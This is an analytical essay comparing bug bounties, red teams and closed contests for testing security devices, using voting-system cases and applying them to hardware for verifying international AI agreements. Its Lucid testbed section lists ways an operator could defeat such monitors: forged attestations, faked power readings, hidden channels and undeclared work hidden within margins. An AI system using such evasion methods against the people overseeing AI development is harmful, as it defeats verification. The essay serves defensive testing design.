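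The Next Web's *Bitfi is threatening the hackers who hacked its ‘unhackable’ crypto-wallet* (2018) reported that Bitfi then hinted, in a since-deleted message, that the researchers should have looked into who they were picking a fight with. The company eventually closed the bounty, withdrew the word "unhackable" and acknowledged researchers' "understandable anger and frustration", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bitfi Retracts ‘Unhackable’ Claims*. McAfee continued to call the wallet unhackable.

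The reporters treated the researchers' attacks as the real result, whether or not the attacks met Bitfi's conditions. A buyer who knew no cryptography could have become suspicious earlier, after reading in the terms that the company wasn't looking for flaws.

### California's voting machines

California reviewed its voting machines in 2007 without offering a prize. Secretary of State Debra Bowen, whose office approves voting systems, hired the University of California to examine machines already in use. The review was expected to cost $1.8 million (electionline, 2007). About $760,000 came from federal funds. The manufacturers paid most of the rest but didn't choose the testers.

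The California Secretary of State released the draft criteria for public comment in March. She later published the contract, the rules for the red teams, the reviewers' names and qualifications, the transcript of a public hearing and separate reports on each system. A judge could use these documents to check nearly everything about the procedure without reading any code.

The red teams showed they could compromise all three systems they tested. Bishop (2007) explained in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams had assumed no help from safeguards outside the machines, such as the counties' own procedures. Critics called this unrealistic. Matt Blaze, who led the review of one system's source code, replied that the machines' built-in protections didn't work.

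On 3 August, four days after the hearing, Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and approved them again with new security conditions. She withdrew approval from a fourth system, made by ES&S, because the company had not complied with the review. ES&S received conditional approval only in January 2008, after reviewers had examined its machine.

The review's main weakness was its schedule. The red teams started in mid-June and had to finish by 20 July. Some documents arrived a week before the deadline, too late to be useful, and some software never arrived. Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, thought it lucky that the machines were bad enough for reviewers to find serious flaws anyway. He warned that next time a manufacturer might stall until the deadline and then claim that its machine had survived rigorous testing. But he took Bowen's decisions as evidence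 that the review was not just for show.

A minister could also have spotted this problem, because comparing the date testers received the documents with their deadline takes no expertise. Bowen's treatment of ES&S suggests solving it by withholding approval until the manufacturer cooperates and the testers have finished.

### Swiss Post's public test

Swiss Post runs an online voting system for several cantons. Although the system isn't security hardware, voters can't inspect it any more easily than a chip. A new version was supposed to let independent checkers confirm that nobody had manipulated the count. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, the federal government and the cantons required a public attack on this version before its first use, in addition to an attack by an accredited laboratory.

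The test ran for four weeks in February and March 2019, with rewards of 100 to 50,000 francs per finding. It was a good test by most of the criteria a layperson can check. Anyone in the world could take part, and Swiss Post published the criteria for rewards and promised not to prosecute people who followed the rules. SCRT, a security company working for the government and the cantons, assessed the reports.

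Swiss Post's press release *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) described around 3,200 international IT experts attacking the system. But according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), 3,186 people registered, 1,090 people or teams logged in, 822 people obtained the voting cards needed to cast test votes, and only 80 submitted reports. SCRT confirmed 16 of their 173 findings, all minor departures from good practice, and rewards totalled 2,000 francs.

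Meanwhile, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira had been studying the source code that Swiss Post had to publish before the test. They found three critical flaws that could have let people manipulate votes undetected, according to PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*. Earlier audits had missed them. Lewis said the team had stayed outside the official process because accepting a confidentiality agreement about a public voting system would have been unethical.

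These discoveries would not have qualified for a reward under the test's rules, because entrants had to demonstrate an attack on the running system and the researchers had shown the flaws in the code and documents. The rules also excluded attacks on voters' computers, the cantons' systems and the companies that printed the voting cards. One of the flaws also affected the older version that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation but withdrew that version from the vote on 19 May.

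Observers disagreed about what the test had achieved. Lewis called it a publicity stunt. Swiss Post and its supplier presented it as something of a success. Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* credited the first serious flaw to the public test. The Chancellery concluded that the most valuable reports had come from people reading the code, and that future programmes should consider rewarding them. It also suspected that publicity about the test had drawn more people to the code, so the test may have been useful in a way its rules did not provide for.

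The authorities then commissioned independent reviews of the older system, including one by Teague and Pereira. This was probably more persuasive than another prize would have been, because officials can't easily dismiss the findings of critics they hired, and voters have little reason to suspect those critics of being too friendly.

Swiss Post resumed public testing in 2021 and later raised its top reward to 250,000 francs, for manipulating votes undetected. In 2026 it also let a limited group attack a version with some protections relaxed, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Post startet neue Runde für Intrusion Tests am E-Voting-System*. Entrants found six flaws that year, none of them critical, and earned 38,000 francs. The headlines gave quite different impressions of this result. Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026) reported six bugs, while Inside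 IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026) reported that hackers had found no hole. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) mentioned one high-risk issue in the text below its headline.

### Publicity and documented coverage

The survey evidence on whether such tests increase public trust is thin. Swiss Post reported a YouGov survey in which 78 percent of people wanted online voting as an additional option and around two-thirds trusted the company's system. In an earlier government study, 68 percent thought online voting should be open to everyone, according to Swissinfo. These figures don't show that the tests made any difference. People may trust the system because they trust Swiss Post, or because they find online voting convenient.

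Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same test and asking how much each group trusted the device. One account would stress the number of hackers, and another would list what they had and had not examined. If the number of hackers were more persuasive, sponsors would have a strong incentive to advertise it, even if it is poor evidence of security.

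An open bounty is easy to follow because everyone understands whether somebody won. Nobody can accuse the sponsor of choosing friendly testers, and the publicity may attract people who find flaws outside the rules, as it perhaps did in Switzerland. But the simple result is easy to exaggerate, as happened in the headline about the "unhackable" Morpheus chip, and the people who best understand what a bounty excludes are often researchers who are annoyed by it.

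A dedicated red team gives an official more to act on. Bowen could attach conditions to each machine because she had reports on what was wrong with it. The record also withstands hostile scrutiny, since critics can dispute particular tests instead of guessing what the testers did. This works only if someone other than the manufacturer chooses the team and the reports are published. Few voters will read them, but journalists, opposition politicians and other experts can.

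Closed contests are less convincing to outsiders. The organiser picks the entrants, so the public can't be sure the best critics got in, and a confidentiality agreement may keep out people like Lewis. An organiser can answer these doubts by letting known critics nominate some entrants and by publishing what each group examined.

If experts will have to defend a decision in public, a record of what independently chosen testers examined is better evidence than a dramatic contest. Publicity is still valuable, mainly because it attracts more critics.

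### When each state trusts only its own attackers

Californians could at least accept their own state university as a tester, but two rival governments may not have a tester they both trust. If Chinese specialists report that they could not break a device, an American minister will wonder whether they are hiding a successful attack, and a Chinese minister will have the same doubt about American specialists.

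Arms-control specialists have long faced this problem with equipment for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead. Inspectors can measure a warhead's radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal secrets about its design. The equipment therefore includes an information barrier, which hides the measurements and gives only a yes or no answer.

The host, the state that owns the warhead, must be sure that the equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets. Specialists call this check certification, though it is quite different from smartcard certification. The inspectors must be sure that the equipment works as designed and that the host has not rigged it to give a positive result. Specialists call this second check authentication.

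When the host and the inspectors each check the equipment, one side's check can undermine the other's. The host will worry that the inspectors added a hidden transmitter if they have had the equipment to themselves, and the inspectors will worry that the host rigged the readings if it had the equipment last. Joint design reduces the problem, since both sides then know what every part is for. Britain and Norway, for example, developed an information barrier together.

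The two sides can also choose units at random. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and five others to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspectors have a 10 percent chance of using it. Rigging more units doesn't help the host. With three rigged units, the chance that the inspectors use one and dismantle neither of the other two is only 5 percent. The host has little reason to object to the dismantling, because the five units leave before they have measured anything and never return. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a rigged unit when they dismantle it.

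Random selection can't reveal a design mistake that all ten units share. The states can look for one through a joint vulnerability assessment, in which specialists from both sides attack the same design and compare what they find. But a state may prefer to keep a successful attack to itself, because reporting it would reveal what its laboratories can do, and an unreported flaw might later be useful for cheating or spying.

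Let *g* be what a state would gain by keeping a flaw secret, *L* what it would lose if its rival exploited the same flaw, and *r* the probability that the rival knows of the flaw or will find it. The state does better by staying silent if:

*g* > *r* × *L*

If being cheated would harm a state twice as much as cheating would benefit it, the state should report only flaws that its rival has more than a 50 percent chance of finding. A joint assessment will therefore tend to turn up the flaws that are easier to find. Each state will be most tempted to hide the flaws it thinks nobody else could find, which are the ones its rival most needs to know about.

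Each state could instead test random samples in its own laboratories and announce only whether it accepts the design or wants a particular part replaced. It could then block a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. A state might still hide a flaw it hoped to use, or keep rejecting designs to delay an agreement. But each minister would at least have advice from a team with no reason to please the other side.

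A successful attack is much easier to share than a failed one. Once somebody publishes the method, both states can repeat it, so they don't have to trust the person who found it. Bounty hunters from any country can therefore convince both governments that a device is flawed, but they can't convince either government that a device is sound, because they would have no attack to demonstrate.

### Hardware for AI agreements

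The same roles appear in proposals for verifying agreements on AI. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state that has to demonstrate its compliance the prover and the state that checks it the verifier. Under many agreements, each state would be both. The paper describes a trade-off between transparency and security, since a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal military or commercial secrets.

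An information barrier may have to work only for a short inspection with both sides in the room, but a device that monitors AI chips might spend years in a data centre owned by the state it is supposed to check. The verifier would need to authenticate the device at installation and also take away random units from time to time, after the owner had erased any secrets, to check for tampering.

Harack and colleagues propose that states install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could analyse sensitive information without exposing it. This would ease the problem because specialists from both sides could guard and examine that one building much more thoroughly than thousands of scattered devices. The hardware in the ordinary data centres would still need to withstand attacks by its owner. Harack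 and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend not relying on any single device. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
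- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

A government that doubted a jointly tested chip could still get some evidence of violations from its own spies. This makes such devices easier to accept, because a violation might be detected even if a device had a hidden flaw.

Baker and colleagues warn that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that states will probably be able to get around the technical ones until research advances considerably. They suggest red-teaming by companies or intelligence agencies, or through a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. All three could find flaws but would not be equally persuasive abroad. Companies may want to sell the devices they test. Intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to conceal a successful attack. A NIST contest with published rules and results might satisfy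 an American minister, but a Chinese minister would notice that a US agency had chosen the entrants and judged their work. China would probably want its own people to attack randomly chosen units of the same device in its own laboratories before it accepted the result.

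## Using the formats together

A sponsor can use more than one format on the same device. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats such as AI and pandemics, offered to fund dedicated teams, closed competitions among vetted experts, or open competitions. It suggested that the ideal applicant might be an experienced team that carried out its own attacks and also ran several competitions over time.

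### Red team first, bounty last

The usual argument for testing in stages is that each format suits a different point in development. A red team can work from drawings and a few samples while the design is still easy to change. A closed contest needs dozens of working prototypes, and its entrants will waste their time if the easy flaws are still there. An open bounty needs devices that strangers can get hold of, and it pays far too much for easy flaws. If a red team finds five of them in two person-months at $20,000 a month, they cost $40,000 to find. A bounty of $20,000 for each distinct flaw would pay $100,000 for the same five.

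Outside experts can criticise a design before a red team tests it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) presents a draft design for monitoring data centres, with questions for outside experts throughout. The hope was to improve the design through "red-teaming on the drawing board" before anyone attacked it in a laboratory. This kind of open review needs no hardware samples, so it can come first even if the bounty comes last.

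For software, ARIA (2026) recommends mathematical proof that a system does only what its specification allows. It cites DARPA's HACMS programme, in which vehicle control systems built this way, including one for a manned helicopter, withstood intense red-teaming. Such proof is harder to obtain for physical parts such as a wire mesh and a metal lid.

The order of the stages may matter less than their timing. Suppose a device has one flaw, which a red team has a 50 percent chance of finding, a contest 40 percent and a bounty 30 percent, all independently. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent, in any order. The order affects only the cost of repair. If the three tests, in the order the sponsor runs them, find the flaw with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, and a repair after each costs *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃, the expected cost is:

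*aR*₁ + (1 − *a*)*bR*₂ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*cR*₃

In this hypothetical example, fixing a flaw costs $20,000 during design, $100,000 on a prototype and $2 million once production has started. The first test takes place during design, the second on a prototype, and the third either before or after production starts.

| Order of tests | Expected repair cost if the last test precedes production | Expected repair cost if it follows |
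|---|---|---|
| **Red team, contest, bounty** | $39,000 | $210,000 |
| **Bounty, contest, red team** | $55,000 | $454,000 |

Starting with the red team saves $244,000 if the last test comes after production starts, but only $16,000 if it comes before. Finishing the last test before production starts saves at least $171,000 in either order. The advantage of starting with the red team is probably larger than these figures, because a public bounty on drawings would find fewer physical flaws than a bounty on a device.

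### The case for concentrating the money

Each format needs its own rules, contracts, samples and judges. If setting up a format costs $60,000, running all three instead of one adds $120,000, enough for six person-months of laboratory work. The remaining budget may be too small for any of them. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice about ARIA's cybersecurity call, offers £2 million to £3 million for a single team, apparently the red team. A sponsor's budget of $1 million is less than half the lower figure, even before setup costs.

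Testing a device before opening a bounty can also make the bounty more expensive, because hunters who know that specialists have already searched the device will doubt that a flaw remains. In the earlier model of entry costs, the prize must be five times as large if hunters put the chance of a remaining flaw at 10 percent instead of 50 percent.

Someone who accepts this argument might spend the whole budget on a public attack on the first working prototype. Nobody is relying on the device yet, so a public break would mean a redesign and some embarrassment for the sponsor. A break three years later could mean replacing every unit. Raspberry Pi ran its RP2350 bounty at launch and had a repaired chip within a year.

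An expensive enclosure is less suited to that approach, because few strangers will have a prototype or the tools to attack it. The money might go further on one good red team, but extra hours from the same people bring diminishing returns and won't reveal the kinds of flaws they would never look for. A sponsor that can afford only a few person-months of testing should spend them on one team. Once that team has had time to try its main ideas, hiring different testers is probably better than paying for more of its time.

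### A field with few testers

AI verification still has few testers of any kind. Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, publishes a progress report on the field called the Verification SitRep. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo rates adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. The SitRep concentrates on recomputation, which means repeating a sample of a data centre's declared work to check that it gives the recorded results. Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms, but graded the security of the checking servers, the installation of network monitors, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

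Amodo and Lucid both build verification technology and would benefit from more spending on it, as Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, acknowledges in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026). The low grades are still believable because they cover work that Amodo does itself. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification for international agreements, and that only about 15 engineers work on it full-time. Researchers at a May 2026 meeting were also still asking what red-teaming frameworks the field needs, according to the programme of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026).

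Because so few people work in the field, most independent testers will have to come from outside it, for example from smartcard laboratories. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports on a workshop of about 40 people and appeals for independent hackers "who love to build and break things". Milton thinks that red-teaming will also need people with experience of nation-state-level attacks. Milton also proposes that the UK AI Security Institute try to disguise AI training as ordinary use of a model, and later host joint experiments with companies and other governments.

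Funders have offered money for some of this work. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through a call that closed in June 2025, but the money also had to cover prototypes, enclosures, workshops and possibly a new research organisation. Longview was particularly interested in flaws that nobody can patch after a chip leaves the factory. It wanted the testers of new devices to work closely with the developers, which speeds up repairs but makes the testers look less independent. It does not appear to have announced how much went to testing.

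The offers in mid-2026 were mostly meant to bring people into the field. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of the May meeting by its co-host FAR.AI, lists quick research grants, an incubator that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving runs for new organisations, and a call for proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Winners of that call get $10,000 and help finding further funding. ARIA's call is about software but comes closer to what a hardware tester would need. ARIA will not let one organisation be both builder and attacker, and pays attackers under a commercial service contract instead of a research grant.

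### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing, an American start-up that sells proof of where AI models run, has the most detailed public plan for testing AI verification hardware. It is setting up a testbed at an unnamed government-funded research institute in Europe. The 18-month project will use two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the institute will attack the equipment while the servers do real work.

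The equipment has several layers, so defeating one should not be enough to defeat the whole system. A controller starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs its power readings. Secure enclaves report which software and model are loaded, while a programmable network card and a traffic limiter restrict and record the data going in and out. Another computer in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs, then issues a receipt cryptographically linked to earlier ones. The operator never has to hand over model weights, training data or customers' data.

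The system is supposed to support three claims about the servers.

| Claim | Evidence | Published target |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the computing takes place** | An identity built into the server, checked against its physical location | Detect any unauthorised move of the AI chips |
| **How the operator uses the chips** | The list of declared jobs, checked against power and network readings | Estimate computation from power to within 10 percent, and detect traffic above approved limits |
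| **Which model is loaded** | Attestation by the enclaves | None specific to this claim |

Lucid must also repair every flaw rated "high" or "critical" that turns up during the test.

The institute sets the test plan, and Lucid does not review it in advance. The two sides agree before testing starts that the results will be published, even if they are bad for Lucid. These terms address most of the complaints about red teams that depend on the maker. The institute also runs the servers, so its attackers have much the same access as a data-centre owner who wanted to cheat. They will try replacing firmware chips, getting in through debugging ports, forging attestations, faking power readings, routing data through hidden channels, flooding the system and physically tampering with it.

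The targets are weaker than the terms. A red team that found nothing would automatically meet the target for repairs, and no target sets a minimum number of attacker hours or a maximum false-alarm rate. The claim about the loaded model has no target of its own, even though it relies on attestation, which Chuang and colleagues have already bypassed on Nvidia's chips. The 10 percent margin on power could also be a problem at scale. If an operator learned to hide undeclared work within it, the hidden work would be equivalent to that of 1.6 chips in this cluster, but 10,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

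Lucid Computing also acknowledges that nobody has solved scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips, that side channels will be measured and limited but not eliminated, and that the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". The system can't detect work on computers that the operator never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for recording the data that enters and leaves AI clusters, doesn't address that problem either. Lucid's list of components doesn't include a tamper-evident enclosure, so the attacks on physical security may reveal little about how well one would work.

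If the system survives, Lucid considers it ready to become a reference design and to be scaled up. That would be a big step after an attack by one team. However, the project plans to publish its threat models, test methods and designs, which would make a later contest cheaper to organise.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written after AI company employees published an open letter on 28 July 2026, describes the testbed as already operating. Lucid, which has about fifteen staff, raised $13 million from investors in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have published any test results. If the 18 months began in summer 2026, they will end around the start of 2028.

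### A $1 million programme for an enclosure

This example shows how a sponsor might divide $1 million between the three formats to test a tamper-evident enclosure for an AI server. All the prices are assumptions. Each enclosure costs $2,000 and contains heaters and a dummy circuit board instead of a real AI server, which would be too expensive to destroy. Skilled work costs $20,000 per person-month. The sponsor can replace a faulty panel on an installed server for $200.

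The threat model assumes that guards check the server room every eight hours. An attack therefore counts as a break if someone opens the enclosure, touches a marked point on the board and closes the enclosure within eight hours, without inspectors being able to tell. Cankaya considers physical monitoring necessary because complete protection against tampering by a highly capable attacker is unlikely soon, if ever.

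To check the last condition, the sponsor puts the attacked enclosure among nine untouched ones. Five inspectors examine all ten separately, and each picks the one that looks most suspicious. The attack passes if no more than one inspector picks correctly. If the tampering is invisible, each inspector has a 10 percent chance of guessing right, and the attack passes 92 percent of the time. If each inspector has an 80 percent chance of spotting the tampering, the attack passes less than 1 percent of the time. This check favours the enclosure, because the inspectors know that one of the ten has been opened.

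| | Red team | Closed contest | Open bounty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testers' fees** | $200,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $290,000 |
| **Samples** | $80,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | $220,000 |
| **Equipment hire** | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| **Judging and inspection** | $10,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| **Repair and retesting** | $80,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| **Reserve for prizes** | $0 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
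| **Total** | **$410,000** | **$370,000** | **$220,000** | **$1,000,000** |

Two people work on the enclosure for five months, with 30 samples to attack. The sponsor then repairs the design and invites six teams to a three-month contest. Each team gets five samples, $15,000 towards its time and $10,000 for equipment, and the contest offers three prizes of $20,000 each for distinct attacks. The bounty opens when the first 100 servers go into use, with two prizes of $50,000 each and 20 samples to lend. In each stage, another ten enclosures stay untouched for the inspections.

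The sponsor also plants ten weak spots in the samples for the red team and the contest. Before anyone starts, it publishes the conditions for continuing.

| Stage | Stop if | Repeat if | Advance if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red team** | It breaks in through something the design can't do without, such as the cooling vents, and nobody can find a repair | It finds a break that the sponsor can repair, or misses more than three planted weak spots | It finds at least seven planted weak spots and can't break the latest version |
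| **Closed contest** | Two teams break in by unrelated methods | One team breaks in, or fewer than three teams find a planted weak spot | Nobody breaks in, and at least three teams find a planted weak spot |
| **Open bounty** | Someone breaks in and a new panel wouldn't prevent it | A new panel would prevent the break, or fewer than five entrants document a serious attempt | At least five entrants document serious attempts, and no known break still works |

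Two unrelated breaks in the contest would end the programme because they suggest that the design has many more flaws. The sponsor would do better to start again than to keep patching. Any repeat of the red-team stage would test only the repaired part, because the budget couldn't pay for another five months. If nobody wins a prize, the reserve can pay for a longer bounty or an easier target.

The bounty mainly tests cheap attacks. An entrant with a one in ten chance of winning $50,000 can expect to profit only if the attempt costs less than $5,000. The whole programme is also small compared with what a government could do. A team of 200 specialists could do the red team's ten person-months of work in about one working day. Passing all three stages would justify using the enclosure in guarded rooms, but not relying on it alone against a state.

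An enclosure that fails this test could still deter a state that has to tamper with many servers, because, as Cankaya points out, a covert cheater loses if it is caught even once. If inspectors catch only 5 percent of attacks, a state that opens 100 enclosures still has a 99 percent chance of being caught. But if inspectors wrongly suspect 1 percent of untouched enclosures, checking 100 of them produces at least one false alarm 63 percent of the time. The sponsor should therefore record how often inspectors miss attacks and how often they raise false alarms, as well as whether an attack passed.

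### If the sponsor can't repair the enclosure later

Now suppose that, with everything else the same, the tamper-detecting mesh is bonded to the server, so that any flaw remains until the server is scrapped. A participant in a bounty on installed servers could then publish an attack that the sponsor cannot stop, so all testing has to finish before production.

| | Panels are replaceable | Flaws are permanent |
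|---|---|---|
| **First red team** | $410,000 | $410,000 |
| **Second red team** | $0 | $230,000 |
| **Closed contest** | $370,000 | $260,000 |
| **Open bounty** | $220,000 | $100,000 |

The second red team comes from a different field and gets eight person-months, 25 samples and $20,000 for equipment. The contest shrinks to four teams. The bounty uses pre-production samples and offers $40,000, some of it for partial results such as getting a probe through the mesh without setting off the alarm.

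With the chances of discovery assumed earlier, a given flaw has a 30 percent chance of reaching production under the original plan, because only the red team and the contest take place before production. If the second red team has a 40 percent chance of finding the flaw, the smaller contest 30 percent and the early bounty 20 percent, the chance of the flaw reaching production falls to about 17 percent.

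The conditions for advancing also become stricter. Any break, including one found through the bounty, halts production until the sponsor has changed the design and the red teams have attacked the new version. The sponsor and the factory have to agree on this in advance, because a factory with a production slot booked will press the sponsor to treat a late break as minor.
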